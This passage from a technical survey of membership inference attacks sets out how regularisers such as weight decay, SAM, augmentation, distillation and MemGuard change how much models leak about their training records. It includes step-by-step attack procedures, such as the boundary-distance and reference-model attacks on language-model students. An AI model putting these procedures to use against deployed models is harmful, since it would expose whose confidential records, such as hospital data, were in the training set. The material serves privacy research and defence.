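A very large penalty divides all the outputs by nearly the same number, and an attacker who sees exact outputs can correct for that. Even a record whose label lies exactly on the line becomes easier to detect, because its shift rises from zero without a penalty to about 1.5 times the spread with a penalty of 90. The attacker in this example knows exactly how predictions vary, whereas a real one must estimate this from shadow models. Rounding the outputs would also hide shifts as small as these.

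Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, prove a related result for linear models with many more parameters than training records. Their attacker sees the model's prediction for a record but doesn't know its true label. Without a penalty, such a model fits every training label exactly, so its predictions for members vary as much as the labels do. Its predictions for non-members vary less as the number of parameters grows. The best attack is therefore to answer "member" when the prediction is far from zero. For 1,000 records whose labels are half signal and half noise, their formula gives an advantage of about 0.50 with 11,000 parameters and 0.80 with 101,000.

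Ridge regularisation reduces the variance of predictions for both members and non-members, but it reduces the non-members' variance so much that the two groups become easier to tell apart. In the calculations of Tan and colleagues, a stronger penalty never lowered the attacker's advantage when parameters greatly outnumbered records. The result assumes normally distributed data, a linear model and an attacker who doesn't have the label and so can't use the loss. With the label, an attacker could identify every member of the unpenalised model's training set, because only members have a loss of exactly zero.

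### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that improves test accuracy and yet can increase leakage, apparently because it makes outputs on new records less variable. It looks for weights whose loss stays low under any small change to them:

minimise over w the largest value of L(w + e) with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ

where e is the change and ρ is its maximum size. In practice, each step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, measures the gradient there and applies it to the original weights.

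Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, compared SAM with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of records. For each method, they trained 256 models on random halves of the data and attacked them with LiRA:

| Data | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, SAM | Members found at 0.1% FPR, SGD | Members found at 0.1% FPR, SAM |
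|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 93.1% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 69.1% | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| Shopping records | 76.5% | 77.4% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Texas hospital records | 46.9% | 49.2% | 6.9% | 8.2% |

SAM had higher test accuracy than SGD and greater leakage on all four datasets. The difference on the shopping records was small, and there was one exception on the hospital data, where the RMIA attack found 2.8% of members under SAM and 2.9% under SGD. Attacks using simple confidence thresholds were also generally more accurate under SAM, including on a set of medical eye images, where attack accuracy was 73% under SGD and 77% under SAM.

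Kim and colleagues trace the effect to non-members. SGD produced more extremely confident predictions on new records, some right and some wrong, and a confidence threshold mistakes these for members. SAM produced fewer of them. In their theoretical account, a linear model has more parameters than records and fits every training label exactly. They represent SGD by the exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖², the same quantity that weight decay penalises. They represent SAM by the exact fit with the smallest

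‖w‖² + η wᵀΣw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and η is now the strength of the extra term. The added term wᵀΣw equals the variance of the model's outputs across new records. Members' outputs stay at their labels under both methods, so the true-positive rate at any confidence threshold does not change. Non-members' outputs move closer to zero, so the false-positive rate falls. The proof covers small values of η under a condition on the data, and a corollary extends it to attacks that, like LiRA, calibrate each record separately. It concerns a simplified stand-in for SAM, so the experiments are the stronger evidence for real networks.

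A model that learns more from rare examples can generalise better and also leak more. Kim and colleagues measured how much more often a CIFAR-100 model classifies an image correctly when that image is in its training data. SAM raised this figure mainly for unusual but valid pictures, such as tigers in water or close-ups of tigers' heads, and less for pictures that are odd in ways that don't recur. Most of SAM's gain in test accuracy came from similarly unusual test images. What the model learns from the few training images of tigers in water helps it recognise others, but also reveals that those few were in the training data.

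The evidence on SAM is mixed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* that SAM substantially reduces how much membership information image classifiers encode during training. They tracked each record's true-positive and false-positive rates through 400 passes over the data, whereas Kim and colleagues attacked finished models and measured success at a fixed low false-positive rate. The different measures may explain part of the disagreement, but neither group ran the other's test.

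Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, trained 44 fully connected networks of different sizes, half of them with weight decay. Here too, networks with higher test accuracy tended to leak more, as measured by LiRA AUC, with correlations of 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on a table of numerical data. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, though, the correlations were −0.13 and −0.37, so the more accurate networks tended, if anything, to expose fewer members to confident identification.

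AUC also correlated with stable rank, at 0.87 and 0.60. The stable rank of a layer is the sum of its squared weights divided by the square of its largest singular value (the most it can stretch an input). It is roughly the number of independent directions that the layer uses. Shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Larger layers have higher stable ranks, however, so part of the correlation may reflect size. Preen and Smith do not report the effect of weight decay separately.

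### Larger models with stronger penalties

Regularisation has a better record when developers strengthen it as the model grows. Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022), in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, studied logistic regression with a ridge penalty and an attacker who knows the record's label. Logistic regression adds up weighted features to give a score z, and converts it into a probability p(z) that the label is 1 rather than 0. For large datasets, they show that training on a record changes its score according to

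z_member = z_non-member + γ × (label − p(z_member))

where γ plays much the same role as leverage. If a record with label 1 would score 0 as a non-member and γ is 2, its score as a member is about 0.67, and the model's probability for the correct label rises from 50% to 66%. With squared error in place of the logistic loss, the same reasoning gives the ridge identity, with h = γ / (1 + γ).

This analysis confirms that a fixed penalty is not enough, because the advantage of a simple loss threshold approaches 1 for any λ as parameters increasingly outnumber records. But if the penalty also grows, the result can reverse. Tan and colleagues calculated the trade-off between privacy and accuracy for data with a few informative features and a long tail of tiny, irrelevant ones. Stronger penalties lowered the attacker's advantage, and larger models could be more accurate than smaller ones at the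 same level of privacy.

They found the same pattern in neural networks, with early stopping as the regulariser. Early stopping limits how long a model trains and so how closely it can fit individual records. They varied the width of networks that classified shopping records or CIFAR-10 images, or translated text. When every network trained until its validation accuracy peaked, the wider ones were more accurate and leaked more. When every network stopped at the same membership advantage, the wider ones had trained for fewer rounds but still made fewer errors on new data. The wider networks appear to learn general patterns faster than they memorise records.

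The two papers by Tan's group reach opposite conclusions about stronger ridge penalties, but they study different attacks. An attacker without the label can use only the spread of predictions, and a penalty can make the difference in spread between members and non-members clearer. If the attacker has the label, they can also use how closely the model fits it, and a penalty loosens that fit. The effect of a penalty also depends on how much the model can memorise. The one-feature model above can't memorise individual labels, so a penalty mainly reduces the variance that hides a member. A model with far more parameters than records can memorise a great deal, so a penalty can remove more. The network experiments support early stopping rather than weight decay, which Tan and colleagues did not vary in them.

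### Weight decay in language and image models

In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested weight decay on language models adapted to a new task. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained model and trains only small matrices added to some of its layers. Weight decay shrinks these matrices, so it pulls the model back towards its pretrained state. They adapted the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 to news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions, using 8,000 to 10,000 examples of each and three passes over the data. They then ran a set of attacks on 512 members and 512 non-members, including some that compared the adapted model with the public pretrained one.

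Without weight decay, the best attacks on the three tasks had AUCs of 76.5%, 72.1% and 77.5%. Ran and colleagues tried four penalties from 0.0001 to 0.1, and none changed these figures by more than 0.3 percentage points. They note that this agrees with earlier work in which weight decay sometimes increased leakage from image classifiers.

The penalties also hardly changed the models. The loss on validation data and the gap between validation and training loss each moved by at most 0.003. This may be because the penalties shrank the weights very little over the whole run. Ran and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, separately from the gradient, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the step size were 0.0001 and each step used 16 examples, which are ordinary settings for LoRA, even the strongest penalty would remove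 only about 2% of a weight's size by the end of training. The experiment shows that usual amounts of weight decay do not protect models adapted in this way, but it did not test a penalty strong enough to alter them. Dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random parts of the network during training, did reduce the leakage in the same set-up, lowering the best AUC by up to 15 points.

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *ImpMIA*, tested weight decay against an attacker who has the model's weights and a pool of candidate records that includes the training data. Their attack relies on the fact that the final weights of a trained network are approximately a weighted sum of gradients from its training records:

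1. For each candidate, compute the gradient of its margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.
2. Find the set of coefficients, one per candidate, with which these gradients best reproduce the model's weights.
3. Treat candidates with large coefficients as likely members.

When the loss and the penalty balance at the end of training, w = −∇L/λ, which is a sum of this kind. Networks trained without weight decay also tend towards such a sum, because gradient descent favours solutions that separate the classes by a wide margin relative to the size of the weights.

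On CIFAR-10, the attack had an AUC of 81% both without weight decay and with a standard penalty of 0.0001. At a 0.01% false-positive rate, it found 2.93% of members without the penalty and 2.76% with it. Among 25,000 training images, that is about 40 fewer members identified, out of more than 700. With no false positives allowed, it found 1.62% without the penalty and 1.41% with it. Golbari and colleagues expected a decline, since regularisation can suppress memorisation, but they tested only one penalty.

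## Augmentation, dropout, distillation and other regularisers

Weight decay only shrinks the weights. Other regularisers change the training records, the labels or the length of training, or switch off parts of the network. Some of them reduce average leakage much more than weight decay does for the same loss of accuracy.

### How each method changes training

Early stopping ends training when the model has learned mostly shared patterns and few details specific to single records, so it should leave a smaller gap between the loss on training records and the loss on unseen ones.

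Dropout switches off each unit of the network with a fixed probability at every training step and keeps them all on after training. No unit can then depend on a few particular others, which should make it harder for the network to store a single record in a narrow combination of units. In image networks, neighbouring units carry nearly the same information, so switching off one removes little. Spatial dropout therefore switches off whole feature maps, the grids of values that show where a learned pattern appears in an image.

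Random cropping is a form of data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the records. It adds a border to an image and cuts out a piece of the original size at a random position. With a border of two pixels on each side, the image can appear in 25 positions. The network seldom gets the same input twice, so it should fit each image less tightly, and members' losses should stay closer to those of non-members. Input noise similarly adds small random amounts to the pixel values so that the network can't rely on the exact values to recognise an image.

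Label smoothing changes the target labels. With n classes and a smoothing strength of ε (no relation to the privacy budget), the targets are

correct class: 1 − (n − 1)ε/n; every other class: ε/n

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the model trains towards 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Raising its confidence from 0.91 to 0.999 does not reduce the loss, so the extreme confidence that marks members should disappear.

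Distillation also replaces the labels, but takes the new ones from another model. The developer first trains a "teacher" on the data in the usual way, and then trains a "student" to reproduce the teacher's outputs on the same records. The teacher's scores z are divided by a temperature T before they become confidences:

confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Scores of 8, 4 and 2 give confidences of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002 at T = 1, and 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at T = 4. The softer targets at T = 4 should reduce the student's overconfidence on members. The student still learns indirectly from the original labels because the teacher trained on them.

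### Eight regularisers against two attacks

Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, compared these methods with weight decay on image networks of four to nine layers, trained on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran two attacks. The first was the loss-threshold attack, with the average training loss as the threshold. The second, called the learned attack below, was a version of the attack by Salem and colleagues. In this version, the attacker already knows whether some records were in the training set and trains a classifier on the target's confidences for them.

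Without regularisation, the results were as follows, with membership advantage in per cent:

| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 92.6% | 81.9% | 57.3% |
| Advantage of the loss-threshold attack | 9.6% | 35.8% | 68.9% |
| Advantage of the learned attack | 8.3% | 18.5% | 49.9% |

Kaya and colleagues tried each regulariser at many strengths and chose settings in three ways. First, they took the setting with the highest test accuracy. They then allowed a relative drop in accuracy of up to 5% or 15%, and within each limit took the setting that gave the loss-threshold attack the lowest advantage. On CIFAR-100, a 5% relative drop lowers accuracy from 57.3% to 54.4%.

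Within the 5% budget, the regularisers changed the attackers' advantage by these relative amounts:

| Regulariser | Loss threshold, Fashion-MNIST | Loss threshold, CIFAR-10 | Loss threshold, CIFAR-100 | Learned attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | −91% | −93% | −80% | −73% |
| Distillation | −95% | −78% | −69% | −100% |
| Spatial dropout | −88% | −60% | −53% | −36% |
| Label smoothing | −64% | −31% | −36% | +34% |
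| Dropout | −85% | −28% | −8% | −17% |
| Early stopping | −80% | −25% | −8% | −21% |
| Weight decay | −73% | −17% | −19% | +36% |
| Input noise | −81% | −22% | −3% | −18% |

Averaged over the three datasets, cropping cut the loss-threshold advantage by 87%, distillation by 81% and weight decay by about 36%. Almost every method worked on the clothing pictures, where there was already little leakage. On CIFAR-100, most methods had little effect, and the average reduction reached only 41% even with the 15% budget.

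Developers who tune regularisation only for accuracy get less protection. At the settings with the highest test accuracy, the average reduction was 40% on Fashion-MNIST, 22% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

Combining two methods sometimes helped. On CIFAR-100, raising the distillation temperature from 50 to 100 hardly changed the loss-threshold advantage, but adding cropping to distillation at T = 50 increased the reduction in that advantage from 69% to 93%, with a 10% relative drop in accuracy. Other pairs interfered with each other. Distillation with weight decay led to a 49% relative drop in accuracy. Distillation speeds up learning and heavy cropping slows it down, so stopping after five passes instead of 30 led to a relative drop in accuracy of 8% with distillation and 46% with cropping.

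These results cover average-case attacks by an attacker who does not adapt to the defence, since Kaya and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows only the original data, not how the developer altered them. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, raise a further objection to attacks based on loss or confidence. On CIFAR-100, they found that such attacks were least likely to recognise the members that the model had memorised most, because these are hard images that still get fairly low confidence. The loss attack was 75% accurate but found only 0.14% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, while LiRA found 25.7%.

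Li and colleagues therefore retested several methods with LiRA, on networks already trained with random cropping and mirror images. Distillation lowered the share of members found at 0.1% FPR from 8.2% to 7.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.2% to 28.7% on CIFAR-100. These reductions are much smaller than those above, though Li and colleagues chose their settings for accuracy rather than privacy. Input noise made no clear difference.

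### Better accuracy with more leakage

Label smoothing can make a model more accurate and easier to attack. On CIFAR-100, the most accurate smoothing setting raised test accuracy from 57.3% to about 60.7%. The loss-threshold attack's advantage fell from 68.9% to about 47%, but the learned attack's advantage rose from 49.9% to about 79%.

Kaya and colleagues suspect that the model overfits the smoothed labels. With 100 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.5, the targets are 0.505 for the correct class and 0.005 for each of the others. The model might reproduce these targets almost exactly on members, but give a new image 0.60 for the correct class, 0.10 for a similar class and very little for the rest. The new image then has the lower loss, so a loss threshold wrongly ranks it as more likely to be a member. A classifier that receives all the confidences can still learn that an even spread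 over the wrong classes indicates membership.

Test accuracy depends only on which class the model ranks first, so a regulariser can improve accuracy on new images while making members' outputs easier to recognise. Weight decay had a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where one setting raised accuracy slightly and the learned attack's advantage by 36%, from 18.5% to about 25%. On CIFAR-100, mild distillation (T = 3) also raised accuracy by 3% and the learned attack's advantage by 24%, but at T = 50 the attack failed almost completely.

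Later experiments confirm that label smoothing can increase the risk of membership inference, but the effect varies. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, found that it raised test accuracy on shopping records from 87.5% to 88.5% and membership advantage from 13.9% to 16.4%. On CIFAR-10, the advantage rose from 22% to 37%, while accuracy fell slightly. Li and colleagues, using LiRA, found that label smoothing cut the share of members identified on CIFAR-10 from 8.2% to 5.2%. On CIFAR-100, it raised both test accuracy and the share of members identified, the latter from 34.2% to 39.2%.

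LiRA uses only the confidence in the correct class, so the spread over the wrong classes can't explain the rise on CIFAR-100. A possible reason is that smoothing holds members' confidence near one fixed target. That would narrow the bell curve LiRA fits for models trained with the record, and a narrower curve can make membership easier to detect.

### Distance to confidence

An attack can fail because the model treats members and non-members alike, or because the attack looks for the wrong difference. To tell these apart, Kaya and colleagues measured how far they had to alter each input before the model became confident about it:

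1. Take the median loss on the training set, and treat any input with a loss at or below it as one the model is confident about.
2. For an input with a higher loss, compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and alter the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each step changes a pixel's value by at most 0.001.
3. Repeat until the loss falls below the median, for at most 100 steps.
4. Record the largest total change in any one pixel, multiplied by 1,000. This is the distance to confidence.
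5. Average the distances separately over training and test images.

The distance-to-confident gap is the relative difference between the two averages:

gap = (average on non-members − average on members) / average on non-members

For the CIFAR-10 model without regularisation, the average was 2.2 on test images and 1.0 on training images, which is 55% lower. The calculation requires the model's weights because it follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

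The table compares this gap with the loss-threshold advantage, at the settings chosen under the 15% accuracy budget:

| Regulariser | Advantage, CIFAR-10 | Distance gap, CIFAR-10 | Advantage, CIFAR-100 | Distance gap, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 55% | 69% | 86% |
| Random cropping | 2% | 4% | 9% | 19% |
| Spatial dropout | 3% | 11% | 32% | 60% |
| Distillation | 5% | 22% | 22% | 64% |
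| Early stopping | 6% | 16% | 46% | 71% |
| Weight decay | 7% | 20% | 56% | 86% |
| Dropout | 13% | 10% | 57% | 78% |
| Label smoothing | 19% | 37% | 44% | 86% |
| Input noise | 20% | 56% | 57% | 82% |

On CIFAR-10, distillation left an advantage of 5% but a distance gap of 22%. Spatial dropout left a similar advantage but a gap half as large. On CIFAR-100, weight decay cut the advantage from 69% to 56% but left the gap unchanged at 86%. Input noise nearly halved the advantage on CIFAR-10 without reducing the gap. Kaya and colleagues suggest that noise only moves the regions where the model is confident, so that simple attacks miss them, and does not prevent overfitting.

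Combining methods narrowed the gap but seldom closed it. On CIFAR-100, cropping with distillation left an attack advantage of 5% and a gap of 22%. Cropping with early stopping brought the gap to about zero but lost 46% of the accuracy. Kaya and colleagues also measured the gap under differentially private training on Fashion-MNIST. With privacy budgets between 2 and 200, the advantage was about 1%, but a large gap remained, and it shrank only with budgets below 2.

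A remaining gap is a warning sign, but Kaya and colleagues did not turn it into an attack, and a difference between two averages doesn't show how many records an attacker could identify. Suppose every member had a distance of 1, while 90% of non-members had a distance of 1 and the other 10% had a distance of 13. The averages would be 1.0 and 2.2, as on the unregularised CIFAR-10 model, and the gap would be 55%. An attacker who knew only the distances would have an advantage of 10%, and could be certain only about the non-members at distance 13.

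An attack based on a related distance does work. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) estimates how much an attacker must alter an input before the predicted class changes, using only the predicted classes. Members tend to need larger changes. On CIFAR-100 models without a defence, this attack was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used the confidences and 83.5% for the correctness-only attack. So an attacker could plausibly exploit distances to confidence too, but the experiment doesn't show how much the gaps in the table would reveal.

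### Augmentation, early stopping and how closely the model fits

Kaya and Dumitras (2021), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, tested seven methods that alter records or labels, along with differential privacy, on three image tasks. Augmentation chosen to improve accuracy did not remove the risk of membership inference, and settings that protected members reduced accuracy. Label smoothing consistently increased leakage. They also developed a measure of how similar two methods' effects are, and found that strong augmentation had much the same effect as a shorter training run.

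The comparison with early stopping suggests that augmentation protects members by keeping the model from fitting them fully. The CIFAR experiments of Rahmani and colleagues partly support this:

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Members LiRA found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 100% | 76.6% | 19.6% |
| Unaltered images, stopped early | 93.6% | 72.3% | 4.6% |
| Unaltered images, stopped earlier still | 86.0% | 68.3% | 0.16% |
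| Cutout (a blanked-out square) | 99.2% | 76.5% | 10.0% |
| Cropping | 95.8% | 84.3% | 0.73% |
| Cropping and mirror images | 92.9% | 82.4% | 0.33% |
| All techniques combined | 94.9% | 89.2% | 0.18% |

Leakage fell as training accuracy fell, but cropping reduced it more than stopping training early did. Two of the models had training accuracies of about 93%. The one trained with cropping and mirror images exposed about a fourteenth as many members as the one stopped early, and it was ten percentage points more accurate on new images.

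These low figures depend on the model not fitting its training data completely. Li and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with cropping and mirror images, but continued until training accuracy reached 100%. LiRA found 8.2% of members at the same false-positive rate, about 25 times as many as in the corresponding model of Rahmani and colleagues. Li and colleagues also ran the attack differently, querying several altered copies of each image. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, randomly replacing some correct labels with wrong ones was the most protective method. It lowered training accuracy to 98.0% and the share of members found from 34.2% to 19.5%, while test accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

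Early stopping has the same limit. Khalil and colleagues found that it reduced the membership advantage on shopping records from 13.9% to 10.4% and raised test accuracy by two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it cut training time by over 40% but left the advantage at 22%, because the network had already reached 99.97% training accuracy by then. Training that stops at the best test accuracy may end only after the model has fitted nearly every member.

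Augmentation can also give an attacker a new signal of membership. A model trained on shifted copies of an image learns to classify those copies correctly, so an attacker can submit the same copies and count how many the model gets right. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* tested this on networks trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Training with shifts of up to five pixels raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened attacks that used the original image, but it strengthened the attack that used shifted copies. That attack did better than the confidence-based attack did on a model trained without augmentation.

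That experiment used every possible shift in every pass over the data, to show the greatest leakage when the attacker's queries match the training images. With the more usual random alterations, augmentation often still reduces leakage. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) reports that an attack on CIFAR-100 was right 97.5% of the time without augmentation. This fell to 89.3% with simple augmentation and 71.0% with random augmentation, even when the attacker also queried altered copies.

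Knowing the developer's method can help the attacker build better shadow models. Rahmani and colleagues found that an attacker who used the same augmentation policy as the target could identify up to five times as many members. When the target used all the techniques together, copying them made the attack less effective. Rahmani and colleagues think this happened because heavy randomness makes it hard to reproduce the data the target was trained on, and because augmentation hides which images are difficult.

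### Protecting only the later layers

Most regularisers act on the whole network, including layers that may reveal little about membership. Fang and Kim (2026), in *Decoupling Generalizability and Membership Privacy Risks in Neural Networks*, investigated which layers leak. They trained one network on all the training images and another on half of them. The images in that half were members for both networks, and the rest were members only for the first. For each image, they measured the distance between the two networks' outputs at a given layer. If membership did not affect that layer's outputs, the distances would have the same distribution for both halves.

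In a 152-layer network trained on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the distributions matched through the first three of four stages and separated in the last. Data augmentation reduced the separation but did not change where it began. In other network designs, the separation could begin earlier.

Fang and Kim then trained a simple classifier on the outputs of each stage. Its test accuracy rose through the early stages and levelled off or fell at about the point where members and non-members separated. They conclude that the later layers learn many features that fit the training images but help little with new ones. Widening the last stage of a smaller network increased the separation but hardly improved accuracy. Giving that stage a grid of 8 × 8 positions instead of 4 × 4 raised test accuracy from 54.6% to 61.5% without markedly increasing the separation.

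They use this to limit the accuracy cost of a defence:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Find the layer where members and non-members begin to separate, and freeze everything before it.
3. Reset the later layers to an earlier state.
4. Retrain only those layers with a method designed to protect members.

RelaxLoss defends against membership inference by keeping the training loss from falling too low. Applied to a whole network on TinyImageNet, it reduced training accuracy from 99.98% to 79.7% and test accuracy from 54.6% to 47.6%. Fang and Kim retrained only the later layers with it and got higher test accuracy with similar or better privacy, in less than half as many passes over the data. Retraining only the final classification layer did not protect members well.

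The separation is incomplete. On CIFAR-100, there was no significant improvement against the correctness-only attack, whose advantage equals the accuracy gap. Fang and Kim used attacks based on correctness, confidence, entropy and learned classifiers, but not LiRA, so their results provide little evidence about the most exposed records. A comparison of distributions over many images could also miss a few unusual images that affect the early layers.

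### On-policy distillation in language models

In the image experiments, distillation was a regulariser. The student trained on the original images, with softened labels to prevent overconfidence. Developers of language models now use on-policy distillation to pass on abilities from a teacher, which corrects text that the student writes. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied a version in which the teacher also has a reference answer that the student never receives.

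The student model generates a response to a prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the teacher model uses the prompt, the reference answer and the student's text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student then generates new responses, so the text it trains on keeps changing. A hospital could use confidential clinical notes as the reference answers and give the student only the case descriptions, but the notes would still influence the student through the teacher's probabilities.

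Ordinary loss attacks detect almost nothing here. On a mathematics model with 1.7 billion parameters, the student's loss on the reference answers gave an AUC of 51.6%, barely above chance. The student never trained to reproduce those answers, so its loss on them need not fall. Lu and colleagues instead examine fresh text from the student:

1. Train eight reference models in the same way on similar data, without the record in question.
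2. Give the target model the prompt and the reference answer, and have it write eight responses.
3. At each token, subtract the highest log-probability that any reference model gives it from the log-probability under the target.
4. Keep positive differences at full size, shrink negative ones by a fixed factor, and average them over the tokens and responses.
5. Treat a high average as evidence of membership.

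Comparing the target with reference models removes changes that any training on similar data would cause. The evidence is sparse, since in the mathematics model the target exceeded all the reference models at only 7% of tokens. An ordinary average over all tokens dilutes this evidence.

Across 15 models for mathematics, medical questions and programming, the attack had a mean AUC of 87.5%, compared with 61.4% for the best existing attack on each model. When Lu and colleagues gave the strongest earlier method the student's own responses too, it reached 82.6%, so most of the improvement came from using those responses. At a 1% false-positive rate, the new attack found between 21% and 74% of members. It still worked when the attacker could see only text, not probabilities, but less well, with AUCs from 66% to 85%.

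The attacker needs a lot to achieve these results, including the original pretrained model, the teacher, the training settings and suitable data for the reference models. When that data came from a different collection of mathematics problems, the AUC on the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 92% to 77%. If a company builds on public models, an attacker might have much of this information.

Lu and colleagues tested two defences on models of that size. Training only small added matrices with LoRA lowered the AUC from 85–97% to 65–79% and kept some of the gain in ability. Adding differential privacy, with a privacy budget of about 8, lowered the AUC further to 49–51%. On a mathematics competition, full training improved on the original model by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for LoRA and 1.7 for LoRA with differential privacy. On medical questions and programming, the private version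 gained less than 0.1 points.

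## Masked outputs and training against a simulated attacker

Regularisers limit overfitting in general, while MemGuard and adversarial regularisation are designed specifically to counter membership inference. Both require the developer to build an attack classifier like the one a real attacker might use. MemGuard alters the confidence scores of a finished model so that this classifier can't tell members from non-members. Adversarial regularisation uses the classifier during training and penalises the model when the attack succeeds.

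### How MemGuard alters confidences

Small, well-chosen changes to an input can make a neural network give the wrong answer. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, turn this weakness against the attacker, whose classifier takes the model's confidences as its input. The developer doesn't know which classifier an attacker will use, but changes that mislead one network often mislead others trained for the same task. The method works as follows:

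1. Run the model on its training records and on some non-members, and train a network g to tell the two sets of outputs apart. For a list of confidences s, g(s) is the estimated probability that the record is a member.
2. When a user submits a record, compute its true confidences s. If g(s) is already 0.5, return them.
3. Otherwise, search for the smallest change r that brings g(s + r) to 0.5. The top class must stay the same, no confidence may be negative, and they must still add up to 1.
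4. Return s + r with probability p, and the true confidences the rest of the time.

The developer sets a budget ε (no relation to the privacy budget) for the average total change in the confidences. If ‖r‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in r, then

p = ε / ‖r‖₁, or 1 if that is smaller

Suppose the true confidences are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the altered ones are (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). The absolute changes add up to 0.76, so with a budget of 0.5 the user gets the altered list with probability 0.66.

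MemGuard aims for 0.5 because an attacker who knew that the classifier was always wrong could reverse its answers. If the model made the random choice in step 4 afresh each time, an attacker could submit the same record repeatedly, collect both lists, and work out the true one from how often each appeared. MemGuard therefore derives the random number from the record, so the same record always gets the same answer.

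Jia and colleagues tested the method on records of places people had visited, on the Texas hospital records and on images of colorectal cancer tissue. Without it, the best attacks were right 81.1%, 74.0% and 63.3% of the time. On the location data, a budget of about 0.8, out of a possible 2, reduced every attack to guessing, including those by attackers who knew about the defence and either trained on altered confidences or rounded the confidences to one decimal place. The method did not change any predicted class. Model stacking, a defence that combines three models trained on separate data, also reduced the attack to guessing on the location data, but it changed 56% of the predictions.

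### What unchanged labels still reveal

A defence that never changes the predicted class leaves training and test accuracy unchanged, so an attack that uses only whether each prediction is correct keeps its full advantage, however the defence alters the confidence scores.

The models in the MemGuard experiments had large gaps between training and test accuracy. The location model had 100% training accuracy and 60.3% test accuracy, the hospital model 99.98% and 51.6%, and the tissue model 99.0% and 72.0%. A correctness-only attack would therefore be right about 69.8% of the time on the location data, 74.2% on the hospital data and 63.5% on the tissue data, with or without MemGuard. On the hospital and tissue data, that is slightly better than any attack Jia and colleagues ran on the undefended models.

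An attacker can learn more from labels by measuring how far an input must move before its predicted class changes. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* and Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, developed this approach independently. Logistic regression shows why the distance is informative. If the model has weights w and gives its predicted class a confidence of p, the distance from the record to the decision boundary, where the prediction flips, is

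distance = log(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖

The numerator is the rescaled confidence φ that LiRA uses. If ‖w‖ is 2, a confidence of 0.98 puts the record 1.95 from the boundary, and a confidence of 0.60 puts it 0.20 away. MemGuard can report 0.60 in place of 0.98, but it does not move the boundary, so an attacker who measures a distance of 1.95 recovers the original confidence. The formula is exact only for this kind of model, but deep networks behave roughly linearly close to each input, so distance and confidence should still rise together.

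A boundary-distance attack needs only predicted classes:

1. Submit the record. If the model misclassifies it, set its distance to zero.
2. Otherwise, start from some other input that the model puts in a different class.
3. Move that input towards the record while keeping it just across the boundary, and use the model's predictions on nearby inputs to choose each direction.
4. When the distance stops falling, answer "member" if it exceeds a threshold.

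The attacker can set the threshold with a shadow model. Li and Zhang also found a way that needs no data resembling the training set. They generated images of random pixels, treated them as non-members, and chose the threshold from the images' distances. In their most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, the average distance was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members.

For data other than images, *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* uses a simpler substitute. The attacker adds random noise to a record, or flips some of its yes-or-no features, and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. The table gives attack accuracies, with boundary distance as the label-only attack on the digits and random noise on the other data:

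| Data | Correctness-only | Confidences, no defence | Confidences, MemGuard | Label-only, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 50.0% | 57.8% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Texas hospital records | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Location records | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

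The label-only attack recovered most or all of what the confidences would have revealed on the shopping, hospital and location records, but on the census records it did no better than checking whether the prediction was right. The confidence attack failed against MemGuard because the attacker had tuned it on undefended shadow models, so it relied on high confidences that MemGuard had removed.

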